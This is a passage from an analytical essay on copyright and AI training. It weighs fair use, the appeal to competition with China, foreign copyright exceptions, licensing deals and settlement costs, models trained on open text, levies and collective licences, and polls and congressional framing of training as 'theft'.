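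The calculation leaves out the likelihood that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American research and, if OpenAI and Anthropic are right, from the outputs of American models. On the other hand, it counts only lost speed, and not the damages that courts could make companies pay for past training. OpenAI and Microsoft alone might face billions of dollars in damages. A sudden bill like that threatens a company more than regular fees do.

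### What other countries' rules show

China is a poor model for American copyright law, but AI companies can cite better ones among America's allies. Since 2019, Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the expression in them, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021 for anyone with lawful access to a work, and owners cannot override it by contract. Both exceptions cover commercial AI training. The EU also lets companies copy works for data mining, but owners can opt out.

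| Place | May a company train without a licence? | What can the owner do? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Often, under fair use, but judges decide case by case | Sue, with the best prospects over pirated copies or direct substitutes |
| China | No clear exception, though one court has favoured tolerance | Complain about unlawful sources, or sue over outputs for small damages |
| Japan | Yes, for purposes other than enjoying the work | Show unreasonable harm |
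| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | Control access to the work |
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Opt out in a form that machines can read |

Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, draws on research with the legal scholar Peter Yu to argue that countries have reached an "equilibrium" without fully agreeing. Most accept that developers may train without permission in some circumstances but not in all. Requiring a licence for every use would therefore make the United States stricter than several democracies, including Japan, as well as China. The companies can argue their case better from these democracies' laws than from China's conduct, because Japan's law is harder to dismiss as disregard for property.

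It is less clear that permissive copyright law produces strong AI industries. Google (2025) told the British government it was "no coincidence" that AI innovation had taken root in countries with fair use or broad exceptions, "such as Japan and Singapore". But both countries have had these rules for years and neither has a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones, while China reached second place without a clear exception. European companies are also behind, which Lehane blames on rigid copyright, but they have much less capital and computing power than their American rivals, so nobody can tell from the comparison how much the opt-out contributed.

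Differences in copyright law between countries do give AI companies a reason to train models abroad. If American courts required licences, a company might train a model in Japan and sell it in the United States. That would hurt companies that build American data centres and reduce what authors gained, but it would not put China ahead.

The EU has tried to remove this incentive. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, explains that the EU's AI Act imposes copyright duties on every provider that sells a model in Europe, wherever the training took place. OpenAI and DeepSeek would both have to meet those duties, even if OpenAI won in New York. The extension to training abroad appears most plainly in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself, so its legal force is open to dispute. If Congress passed a similar rule with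 clear wording, Chinese companies would gain no advantage over American ones in the American market. However, the rule would not cover models that China uses at home or in its armed forces, which are the ones that worry the Justice Department.

### Does the national interest belong in fair use?

Congress listed four factors for judges to consider when deciding fair use, and competition with foreign powers is not among them. Judges may consider other factors, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court held that they can take public benefits into account under the fourth, the effect on the market. The Justice Department relies on that holding. But the Court also asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's concern for new expression, and a benefit such as faster missile targeting has very little to do with that concern.

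The department's lawyers argue that creative benefits "often overlap with national security interests". Their example is an official who uses a model to draw conclusions from facts reported in the *New York Times*. Copyright does not protect facts, so the official is already allowed to draw conclusions from them. Although the example shows that language models are useful to the government, it gives no evidence that training them serves the purposes of copyright.

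Sag would be surprised to see a court give the national interest as its reason, but not if judges took it into account "below the surface". Edward Lee gives it a larger role in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, arguing that technological innovation and creative work both serve the national interest and that judges should weigh both. That is a fair reading of the constitutional aim of promoting "Science and useful Arts", but it means the national interest includes authors' interests too.

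A more basic problem with the fourth premise is that even if the country needs unlicensed training, it does not follow that authors should bear the cost. When the government takes land for a military base, it pays the owner. Congress has similarly allowed copyright owners to claim compensation from the United States when a company infringes while acting for the government and with its consent. The Justice Department says in a footnote that this law does not apply, because the government did not authorise OpenAI's copying and the copying was not for its benefit. It can hold that position and still believe that AI helps national security. But the need for a strong AI industry is then a reason to make sure that training goes ahead, and does not settle whether companies, taxpayers or nobody should pay authors.

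### The artists' reply

Within days, more than 400 people in film and music, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, responded to OpenAI in a March 2025 letter to the White House. They wrote that American leadership in AI "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries". Fox News quotes their figures for the industry as 2.3 million jobs and $229 billion in annual wages. They saw no reason to weaken copyright, because AI companies could negotiate licences as "every other industry does".

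The signatories credit copyright with helping America to flourish, and the Copyright Alliance (2025) writes that it made the country "the global leader in the creative and digital industries". In his submission for OpenAI, Lehane credits fair use for America's many AI start-ups and research breakthroughs. The United States has had both strong copyright and broad fair use for as long as these industries have existed, so its success does not show which helped more.

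Earlier American history complicates the artists' argument. Until 1891 American law gave foreign authors no copyright, and publishers in New York and Philadelphia reprinted British novels without paying for them. Charles Dickens complained about this on his American tour of 1842. The country's publishing industry grew partly through this unpaid reprinting, and the Justice Department now says some foreign competitors treat American writers in much the same way.

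The artists have a stronger argument when they say that a rival's conduct does not justify one's own. Vitale (2025), who leads CreativeFuture, a coalition that campaigns for strong copyright, makes this point most forcefully in *CreativeFuture Comments for OSTP on AI*, writing that America wins only by "playing by our rules and not China's". Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, made a similar argument in reply to Trump, saying that America's advantage over China lies in its ingenuity and creativity (Publishers Weekly, *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright*, 2025).

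Lehane is vulnerable to this reply because, earlier in his submission, he criticises the Chinese Communist Party for seeing violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw". He cannot easily condemn that attitude and also use it as the standard for what American companies should be free to do.

But Vitale assumes that "our rules" forbid unlicensed training, which is the point in dispute. Fair use is also an American rule, with roots in an 1841 Massachusetts case, so a company that wins on fair use has not imitated China. Whether training is fair use does not depend on how Chinese companies behave. If it is not fair use, their behaviour might be a reason for Congress to change the law, but it would not be a defence in court.

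### A shared goal

Entman's four functions of a frame, which earlier described the artists' texts, fit their opponents' texts equally well.

| Function of the frame | OpenAI, March 2025 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | American developers could lose data that Chinese ones can use | Broad liability would hold back AI, science and new publishers |
| Cause | "Copyright arbitrage", which democracies create through their own laws | A "misunderstanding" of fair use |
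| Moral judgement | Training is part of the "freedom to learn" | Fees would be "subsidies" for old media companies |
| Remedy | Preserve fair use, with government help in court | Rule that training is fair use and leave any change to Congress |

OpenAI's phrase "freedom to learn", like the artists' word "theft", builds a moral judgement into the description of AI training. Few people would charge a student for learning, and the phrase makes a company's commercial interest sound like everyone's right. In his submission's discussion of copyright, Lehane writes that training does not erode the commercial value of existing works, but he does not mention pirate libraries or authors who lose commissions.

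Both sides want America to lead in AI, and disagree only about whether copyright or its absence endangers that lead. In January 2025 Trump made it national policy to keep America dominant in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Lehane quotes this passage on his first page. The Copyright Alliance repeats the three aims in a heading and argues under it that respect for copyright promotes them. Vitale wants the government to ensure that America continues to lead in AI, and the coalition warns in its launch release of a threat to "America's AI superiority".

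Lobbyists had good reason to argue this way, because the administration had already chosen the goal and asked them how to reach it. As a result, neither side has to say how large a lead the country needs, or how much it should give up to keep one. If a seven-month lead and a five-month lead are equally safe, the country could accept some delay to pay authors. The signed statement comes closest to avoiding the contest with China. In it, the artists boast about American creativity but do not mention a rival country, and their complaint would be the same if China had no AI industry.

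## Can licensing deliver both advanced AI and creators' rights, and who would gain?

The signers promise that with licensing "it is possible to have it all". In music and image generation they are largely right, because a few companies control many of the valuable rights and have already licensed them to developers. Nobody has yet shown the same for the leading language models. A model that researchers trained in 2025 using only openly licensed text performed about as well as one Meta had released two years earlier. Even where licensing works, much of the money goes to companies that own or host the works, and they don't always share it with the creators.

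### What developers buy

Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 publicly known deals since January 2023. It quotes a former Meta dealmaker who says there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, which would mean 4,500 to 9,100 in all. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) reports that British publishers' trade association puts the market's true value at "many multiples of public estimates". Outsiders can't check either claim, and publishers have an interest in making the market look large.

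The deals also differ in what they allow. Publishers Weekly's *As Industry Demands AI Licensing Frameworks, Emerging Tech Can Help* reports that the magazine company Condé Nast licenses training, retrieval and access separately, so a developer may pay to fetch articles for a chatbot's answers without the right to train on them. The prices below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Type of material | Example | Price | What the developer may do |
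|---|---|---|---|
| News | *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Train models, and show summaries and excerpts |
| Forum posts | Reddit and Google, 2024 | $60 million a year | Get a live feed of posts, and train on them |
| Books | HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per title for three years | Train, with limits on quoting the book |
| Music | Three major record companies and Klay, 2025 | Not disclosed | Train a model for a licensed music service |
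| Film characters | Disney and OpenAI, announced in 2025 | No fee disclosed | Let users make short videos of over 200 characters, without training on Disney's films |
| Collective licence | Swedish songwriters' society STIM, 2025 | Fees and a share of revenue | Train on songs by members who opt in |

In the Disney deal, the money would have gone from the rights holder to the developer. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let users of OpenAI's video app, Sora, generate clips of characters such as Mickey Mouse. Disney dropped the plan in March 2026, after OpenAI decided to close Sora. The deal would have protected actors by excluding their faces and voices, but it is poor evidence of what training data is worth.

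The Copyright Alliance's brief in the OpenAI case has a similar problem. Under a heading about "robust" markets for AI training licences, it cites Getty Images' agreement to let the search company Perplexity display Getty's pictures in its answers. Other deals it cites there, such as Klay's with the record companies, do involve training.

### Sag's argument from scale

Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, accepts that these deals are real but denies that more of them could replace fair use for developers. He points out that many are partly or mainly about access. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could not sue Google for infringement. Google pays Reddit for a reliable feed because a scraper would break whenever Reddit redesigned its pages. Sag describes OpenAI's deals with Axel Springer and News Corp as fees for paywalled articles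 and the right to summarise them, although OpenAI's announcement of the Axel Springer deal also mentioned training.

Sag's main objection is that the organisations worth negotiating with don't have enough text. He sees their archives as a useful supplement to a much larger body of training data. He and Peter Yu calculate that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used to train Llama 3, and that text would be almost entirely newspaper prose.

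Most of the remaining text belongs to millions of people who have never offered a licence and would be hard for a developer to find. Any one work adds almost nothing to a large model, so finding its owner and agreeing a price would cost more than the work is worth. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) says licensing can handle millions of rights, as it does in music, but not billions.

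The film industry offers some support for this argument. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom video model on its library of more than 20,000 titles. A year later, a person familiar with the project told TheWrap that the library was too small to build a model from, and that even Disney's would be too small.

Sag's point that each work contributes almost nothing also supports the artists' case. If leaving out one novel makes no noticeable difference, a developer can easily respect that novelist's refusal. The difficulty of licensing everything is a good reason not to make developers ask every owner in advance, but it hardly justifies ignoring an owner who has already refused.

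### The reply from right holders

The Copyright Alliance, an ally of the campaign, concedes in *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential* that licensing everything scraped from the internet "may not be practical", but says voluntary deals would still cover vast quantities of carefully selected work. Its chief executive, Kupferschmid, went further in June 2026, calling licensing the backbone of AI innovation in the title of *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. An op-ed in DC Journal, which also uses the backbone image, says most of the big AI companies already license huge numbers of works for their consumer services. Amazon and Google, for example, each offer more than 100 million songs for streaming.

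That comparison is fair for music. A streaming service can license most of the songs people want from a few record companies, publishers and collecting societies, and so can the developer of a song generator. Klay says it trained its model entirely on licensed music. Image generators are similar, since agencies such as Getty already hold large, labelled collections. But no agency licenses recipe blogs, product reviews or old forum arguments, which make up a large part of what a language model learns from.

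A developer could therefore license only the professional work, which is roughly what the Copyright Alliance has in mind. But copyright covers a teenager's blog post as fully as a novel, so if a court decided that training needs permission, developers would need it for both.

In practice, the blogger would rarely sue. American copyright owners have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can go to court. To claim damages without proving a loss, they usually need to have registered it before the copying. Most publishers register their books, but hardly anyone registers a blog post. A developer could license the registered works and use the others without a license, accepting the risk of a lawsuit. This would make a licensing rule affordable, but only because the law is much less useful to amateurs than to publishers.

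In the brief that Blanchett joined, the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency also argue that training licences are workable. The director Steven Soderbergh and the musician Nick Hexum joined it too, according to Hendrix. The foundation offers one way to make asking for permission easier. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that Blanchett helped to found it in May 2026, under the name RSL Media, to let people state their wishes about AI in a form that machines can read. On the foundation's website, *Protect Human Creativity*, a person can mark a use as allowed, prohibited or allowed with terms, such as payment.

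If enough people registered, a developer could check millions of works automatically instead of writing to their owners. It would still have to work out who owned each file it had collected. The foundation also says it is "not a licensing organization", so someone else would have to set prices and collect the money.

### What Anthropic's settlement implies about cost

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors covers 482,460 books, which is about $3,109 a book before lawyers' fees. The table applies this figure to larger collections.

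| Collection | Number of works | Cost at $3,109 each |
|---|---|---|
| Books in the settlement | 482,460 | $1.5 billion |
| Files Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries | About 7 million | $22 billion |
| Works in the publishers' claims against OpenAI and Microsoft | 10.8 million | $34 billion |
| All books ever published, by Google's 2010 estimate | About 130 million | $404 billion |
| One billion web pages | 1 billion | $3.1 trillion |

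The richest companies could afford the amount in the second row, which is about 5 percent of what OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on data centres over three years. No company could pay the amount in the last row, but it assumes a price of $3,109, which nobody would charge for an ordinary web page.

The settlement is a poor guide to licence prices because Anthropic paid for having downloaded and kept pirated copies, not for a licence. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, and the settlement gives Anthropic no right to train on the books in future. Second-hand copies to scan might have cost only $10 or $20 each.

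The amount also reflects what a jury might have awarded. Statutory damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 a work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 books, that means between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even if it thought the maximum very unlikely, whereas a company negotiating an ordinary licence can walk away.

Finally, only about one file in 14 led to a payment from the settlement, partly because many files were duplicates. To qualify, a book also needed a standard book number and timely registration with the Copyright Office. The average across all the files was about $214, although the authors who qualified got far more.

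The HarperCollins deal is a better guide, since both sides were free to refuse. Microsoft paid $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. But HarperCollins offered only selected non-fiction from its older list. A developer that wanted every old book would pay much less per title on average, though a publisher can sell the same non-exclusive licence to several developers.

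#### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose instead that AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund for everyone whose writing is in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and the fund divided the money by length. A 100,000-word novel would earn $8.33 a year, and a 500-word blog post would earn 4 cents.

The American songwriters' society ASCAP, which Sag uses for comparison, doesn't pay less than $1 by direct deposit or less than $100 by cheque. Under those rules, a blogger would have to write about 12,000 words to get a deposit, and a novelist would have to write 12 novels to get a cheque. Meta told the Copyright Office that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small". The Copyright Alliance answers that this is no excuse for not paying, and that small sums add up, as they did for the owner of the *Sesame Street* theme song. But that song earned money because television stations kept playing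 it, and a developer can't easily tell how often a model draws on a particular book.

If the fund paid only for the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, each book would earn $2,073 a year. Licensing can provide a useful income if it covers a limited class of professional works, but hardly any if it covers everyone whose writing helped train the models.

### Models trained on licensed or open text

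The best-known test of whether a language model can do without unlicensed work is the Common Pile, which researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and other institutions released in June 2025. Its eight terabytes of text come from 30 sources and include scientific papers, government documents, computer code and old books. All of it is out of copyright or carries an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it.

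The researchers trained Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model, on two trillion tokens of this text. The table compares it with Llama 2, which Meta trained on the same amount of ordinary data in 2023, and with Alibaba's Qwen3, released two months before Comma.

| | Comma | Llama 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
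| School and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 50% | 46% | 77% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 64% | 76% | Not compared here |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 44% | 26% | Not compared here |

Comma beat Llama 2 on knowledge and programming, probably because so much open text is science and code. It did worse on common sense, which models learn partly from chatty personal writing that few people put under an open licence. The large gap with Qwen3 shows how much harder it is to keep up when less text is available, but not that unlicensed text is better, because Alibaba used 18 times as much text and generated some of it with other models.

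Training only on old books is a more severe restriction. In April 2026, a team including the AI researchers David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States. It did worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered closed about half of the gap.

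These models are good enough to disprove the claim that useful AI requires unlicensed work. They are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and no company is known to have built a leading model entirely from licensed and open text. A developer with a large budget might still be able to do so by adding paid archives to the open material.

Comma's success is only partly good news for artists, because its makers respected consent without paying anyone for the text. The better a model can become on free material, the less a developer needs to offer a novelist. Artists would earn the most if good models required their work, but in that case the companies' warnings about licensing would also be more credible.

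### Who gets paid

Licensing does not always pay the people who wrote the material. Google pays Reddit for posts that Reddit's users wrote, and the users receive nothing. The licence is lawful because they had already agreed, under the site's terms, to let Reddit pass their writing on.

Hogg and Garcia expect this pattern to spread. If Congress treats training as theft, they write, the likely winners are "major rightsholder conglomerates" with large catalogues and technology companies rich enough to pay them. They expect small publishers, independent labels, start-ups and working artists to lose. *ARTificial* similarly predicts that the "usual intermediaries" will capture the money and may not pass it on.

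The campaign's defender on IPWatchdog replies that independent artists would be "in a far worse position" if training needed no licence, because they would have "nothing to offer in a negotiation". This is true, and it is the best argument for a right to license. Without that right, an illustrator and a record label both get nothing. But even with it, an illustrator with 200 pictures is too small for a developer to bother with, while the label's lawyers are already negotiating. Hogg and Garcia can therefore be right about who would gain most, although their critic is right that artists would gain something.

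They are less convincing about start-ups. Copyhype, a blog that favours strong copyright, points out that developers already pay to collect and clean data, so a licence is one cost among many. The Copyright Alliance adds that owners can charge a small company less than a large one. But exclusive deals could shut small companies out no matter what they were willing to pay. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that powerful technology firms are already "locking up data" this way. A ban on exclusive training licences would address this without making training free.

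#### The record labels' deals

Complete Music Update reports that musicians' groups around the world object to the secrecy of the major labels' AI deals. When Universal announced its agreement with Udio, Irving Azoff, a manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, said that in such partnerships "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps".

Musicians need several figures to know whether he is right. A label might receive royalties, an advance, shares in the AI company and compensation for past copying. Royalties are usually tied to particular recordings, so the label knows which artists to credit. It has more freedom to decide how much of an advance or shareholding, if any, to share with them. Many artists also owe their label for money it spent on their albums. If the label sets AI income against that debt, an artist may be credited with a payment but receive no cash.

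Universal and Warner have said artists can choose whether to take part in the new services. That choice gives a star real power. A little-known band can also refuse, but it can't judge the offer without knowing what the label is getting.

Online platforms made similar deals a decade ago. *Privatizing Copyright*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how YouTube and Facebook came to govern the use of music and film through "highly confidential licensing agreements" with large copyright holders. Because the agreements are confidential, artists who depend on them can't read them. According to the article, these agreements largely replaced the public rules that Congress had written.

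Book publishers have sometimes been more open. HarperCollins, for example, asked each author for permission and named the price. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, sold Microsoft access to its authors' work without doing so, and scholars complained in 2024 that they had learned of the deal from news reports. Taylor & Francis's parent company expected to make more than $75 million that year from AI deals. Authors can do much about this by insisting that their contracts include a separate right to approve AI licences and a fixed share of the fee.

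### Opt-outs, collective licences and levies

Lawmakers who want artists to have more control or more money have several options besides requiring individual deals.

| Arrangement | Can an artist refuse? | Who is paid? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Yes, by objecting | Nobody, unless the refusal leads to a deal | Artists have to watch for copies everywhere |
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by not joining | Members | It leaves out everyone who hasn't joined |
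| Extended collective licence | Yes, by objecting | Members and others who claim their share | It needs a new law |
| Levy | No | Whoever the law names | Politicians set the price |
| Compensation for proven losses | No | Artists who can prove a large loss | Proof is expensive |

Opt-outs cost developers the least. In a 2025 study, Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on data that either included or excluded websites that had blocked AI crawlers. Excluding those sites had almost no effect on the models' general knowledge, but it weakened their knowledge of specialised fields such as biomedical research when major publishers were excluded. Swiss researchers then built Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens after removing sites that had opted out. Apertus averaged 67.5 percent on six tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3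 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, but it did worse on factual knowledge.

These results support the signers' claim that developers can respect refusals and still build good models. They also explain why an opt-out rarely brings in money. If a developer loses almost nothing when a website's owner opts out, it has little reason to pay for permission. And an illustrator can block crawlers on her own site but not on a client's site or a fan's page.

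A collective licence gives small artists some of the bargaining power they lack alone. *Collective Management* (2026), from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, describes how a collecting society pools its members' rights, collects the royalties and divides them by set rules. STIM's licence for songwriters is an early attempt to do this for AI. The licence requires software that estimates which songs influenced a generated track. This would answer Sag's objection that nobody can trace a work's contribution, but it is still uncertain whether the estimates are accurate enough to decide people's income.

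Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that most collective licensing in the United States is voluntary. Under an extended licence, a collecting society can also license the works of people who haven't joined, unless they object. The Nordic countries have used such licences for decades. According to a news report on Currier's copyright blog, the Copyright Office thought in 2025 that government intervention would be "premature" but named extended licensing as an option if the market failed. Extended licensing would solve much of the problem of finding owners, but payments could still be tiny.

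A levy is a charge that the law imposes on a product or company to pay for copying. Since 1992, American importers and makers of certain digital music recorders have paid 2 percent of the price into a fund for musicians, songwriters and their companies. A 1 percent levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has proposed a levy on AI output, with part of the money going to grants and social support for authors. Such grants could reach beginners, who have no earlier work to license.

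The law can also protect the artists' share. When an American internet radio station plays a recording under the statutory licence, 45 percent of the royalty goes to the featured performers and 5 percent to backing musicians. This money goes to them directly, so their label can't keep it to cover what they owe it. An AI levy with the same rule would probably do more for most musicians than the labels' secret contracts.

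The economist Joshua Gans would go further in the companies' favour. As Brinsa (2026) describes Gans's proposal in *Involuntary Credit*, companies could train on anything, and creators could later recover lost profits if their losses passed a threshold. Unlike a licence fee, this would direct money to the people AI had harmed most. But Brinsa objects that a novelist whose income has collapsed would have to pay for an expert to prove why. She would have to separate the effect of AI from that of changing tastes or a weak new book. The plaintiffs in the Meta case could not do this even with a legal team.

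Gans's proposal and a levy would also let companies keep using artists' work "without authorization", which the signers object to. An artist who mainly needs an income might accept that, but one who doesn't want to help build AI at any price would be better off with an opt-out that pays nothing.

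## Have the public and lawmakers taken up the artists' framing?

Polls suggest that most Americans with an opinion want limits on AI training, and speakers at a Senate hearing in July 2025 described such training as theft and piracy. The polls and the hearing came before "Stealing Isn't Innovation", so the campaign did not cause these views. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on AI training, and the White House had asked lawmakers to leave fair use to the courts.

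Film, music, photography and technology outlets covered the campaign's launch, and the *New York Times* carried its advertisements. The campaign's defender on IPWatchdog calls the "breadth and reach of agreement" staggering, and cites the support of the Copyright Alliance, which represents more than two million creators and 15,000 organisations. But these are membership figures, which don't measure support among the general public, and a photographer who joined a trade association for its legal advice has not necessarily endorsed the slogan.

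### What pollsters asked

The largest survey on AI training predates the campaign. In May 2024, YouGov (2024) asked American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". More than twice as many said no as yes, but over a third were unsure.

The Human Artistry Campaign has paid for at least two polls. The first, described in Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025), surveyed only people who had voted for Trump. The second, reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026), surveyed Americans more widely and found more support for protecting copyright than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology.

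Three other polls covered AI policy but not copyright. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about disclosing how AI was trained. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) and *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) included questions that mentioned China.

| Poll | Paid for by | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | YouGov | 12,841 adults, 3 May 2024 | Whether AI companies "should or should not be allowed" to train on the open internet | 20% should, 44% should not, 36% unsure |
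| Hot Air | Human Artistry Campaign | Trump voters, July 2025 | Whether developers should get permission from writers and artists before training for-profit models (paraphrase) | 87% agreed |
| University of Maryland | The university | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | Whether to require disclosure, on request, of how decision-making AI was trained (paraphrase) | 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats in favour |
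| Balara | Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (paraphrase) | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Jones | Human Artistry Campaign | Americans, March 2026 | Support for AI guardrails, copyright protection and leading China (paraphrase) | The first two were more popular |
| Napolitan News Service | Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, 9–10 March 2026 | "Which is a bigger risk", limited regulation or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules, 23% unsure |

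### How the wording changes the answer

The coalition's 87 percent is almost twice YouGov's 44 percent. Part of the gap comes from people who told YouGov they were unsure. Without them, 69 percent opposed the training. The rest could come from the wording, since the coalition asked about "writers and artists" and "for-profit" models, while YouGov asked about the open internet. It could also come from the different samples and dates, or from people's tendency to agree with statements pollsters read out. The two polls aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

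Many people also know little about what the companies do, so the wording of a poll question may easily sway their answers. In another YouGov poll, 28 percent of Americans thought AI companies rarely or never ask permission to use someone's material, and 22 percent thought they always or usually do.

The companies' side also commissions polls. In Britain, their trade body CCIA published *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), whose title is sharply at odds with the coalition's findings. British voters may differ from American ones, but CCIA also uses the phrase "research and training", which sounds more like a public good than like a company using a novelist's books for profit.

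University of Maryland researchers showed people arguments for and against a disclosure rule. A majority found it convincing that the rule would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy, but far more were convinced that disclosure is needed to audit AI programs and check that their data wasn't collected illegally. This is encouraging for the artists, because people backed disclosure after hearing the case against it. However, the question was about AI that makes decisions, not AI that generates songs, and the more convincing argument was about auditing as well as legality.

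Mentioning China does not seem to turn most voters against caution. The careful option led by about 60 points in the Fox News poll, while worry about limited regulation led by only 10 points in the Napolitan poll. Both questions mentioned China, so that alone can't explain the difference. Fox asked about taking care, while Napolitan asked about "strict government regulations", which many Americans dislike for other reasons.

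The coalition's March 2026 poll result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can strongly support both copyright and American leadership. The greater popularity of one does not show which they would give up. AI companies claim that the country has to choose between the two, so a poll testing that claim would need to have respondents make the same choice.

### Does the word "theft" change minds?

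One poll used the artists' vocabulary. Radio Ink's *Poll* reports that 76 percent of voters were concerned about AI "stealing or reproducing" journalism, and 77 percent supported a law against AI republishing it without permission or compensation. Curtis LeGeyt, who heads the broadcasters' lobby, introduced the poll, and Tommy Binion of the polling firm OnMessage presented the results. The questions were mainly about what AI produces, and nobody asked a comparison group the same question without the word "stealing".

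Messages against piracy can backfire with some people. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Kate Whitman, Zahra Murad and Joe Cox tested such messages on 962 adults. A threatening message cut women's intention to pirate by about half but raised men's by 18 percent. The researchers explain the rise as reactance, the urge to resist when someone threatens one's freedom. The artists' slogan might avoid this problem, because the artists are accusing large companies and asking nothing of the voters who read it.

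Studies of single words and metaphors have produced mixed results. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people were more likely to propose tougher policing after reading that crime was a "beast" attacking a city than after reading that it was a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 and found no effect. "Theft" might have a larger effect than "beast", because it accuses someone of a specific wrong.

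Voters also hear from the other side. In experiments that Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and opposing arguments could cancel each other out. If that holds for the debate over AI training, repeating "theft" in advertisements will do little to persuade people who find the warning about China equally convincing.

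None of these experiments tested "Stealing Isn't Innovation" or any other description of AI training. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a description of the same training as theft, unlicensed copying or learning, and then ask them all about the same law.

The public may care more about credit than either side does. In 2015 the law professor Gregory Mandel and two psychologists reported that Americans most commonly believe intellectual property law exists to prevent plagiarism. In a February 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of adults said generative AI programs need to credit their sources. The signers ask for licensing deals but do not mention credit.

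### Theft and China in Congress

In July 2025, six months before the campaign, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Too Big to Prosecute?" on the AI industry's "mass ingestion" of copyrighted works. *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (McDermott, 2025) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, accused AI companies of theft. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) quotes testimony from Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, and the novelist David Baldacci. Pritt accused AI companies of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". Baldacci said he felt that someone had "stolen" everything he had ever created.

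The coalition's later phrase "illegal mass harvesting", which Allegro reprints, sounds much like the title of that hearing. The coalition may have borrowed from the senators, but both could have taken the language from years of argument over file sharing.

Other lawmakers who support the artists use milder language. When Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a bill on AI training records in January 2026, she objected to the use of creators' work "without their permission and without compensation". Nathaniel Moran of Texas, her Republican partner on the bill, spoke of "protecting American creators". His phrase resembles the statement's appeal to national interest, but neither lawmaker described AI training as theft in the remarks Giella quotes.

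The appeal to competition with China is also common in Washington, and it doesn't always favour the companies. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, agreed with the companies at a Senate hearing in May 2026 that America is in an AI race with China. But he said it should not be a race to the bottom and must protect copyright owners.

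### Was there an exemption to defeat?

The notice that warned potential signatories of a copyright exemption for AI training did not name a bill. The Trichordist did not name one either when it told readers not to trust an "AI czar" who wanted to legalise taking artists' work. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, also names no bill that would exempt training. It lists only some of the relevant bills, so it could have omitted a minor one, but there is no evidence that an exemption was close to passing.

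The organisers still had some reason to worry. Trump had already said that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book. In December 2025 he had told his advisers, including David Sacks, the "AI czar", to draft recommendations for a national AI law. The recommendations were unfinished when the artists signed their statement.

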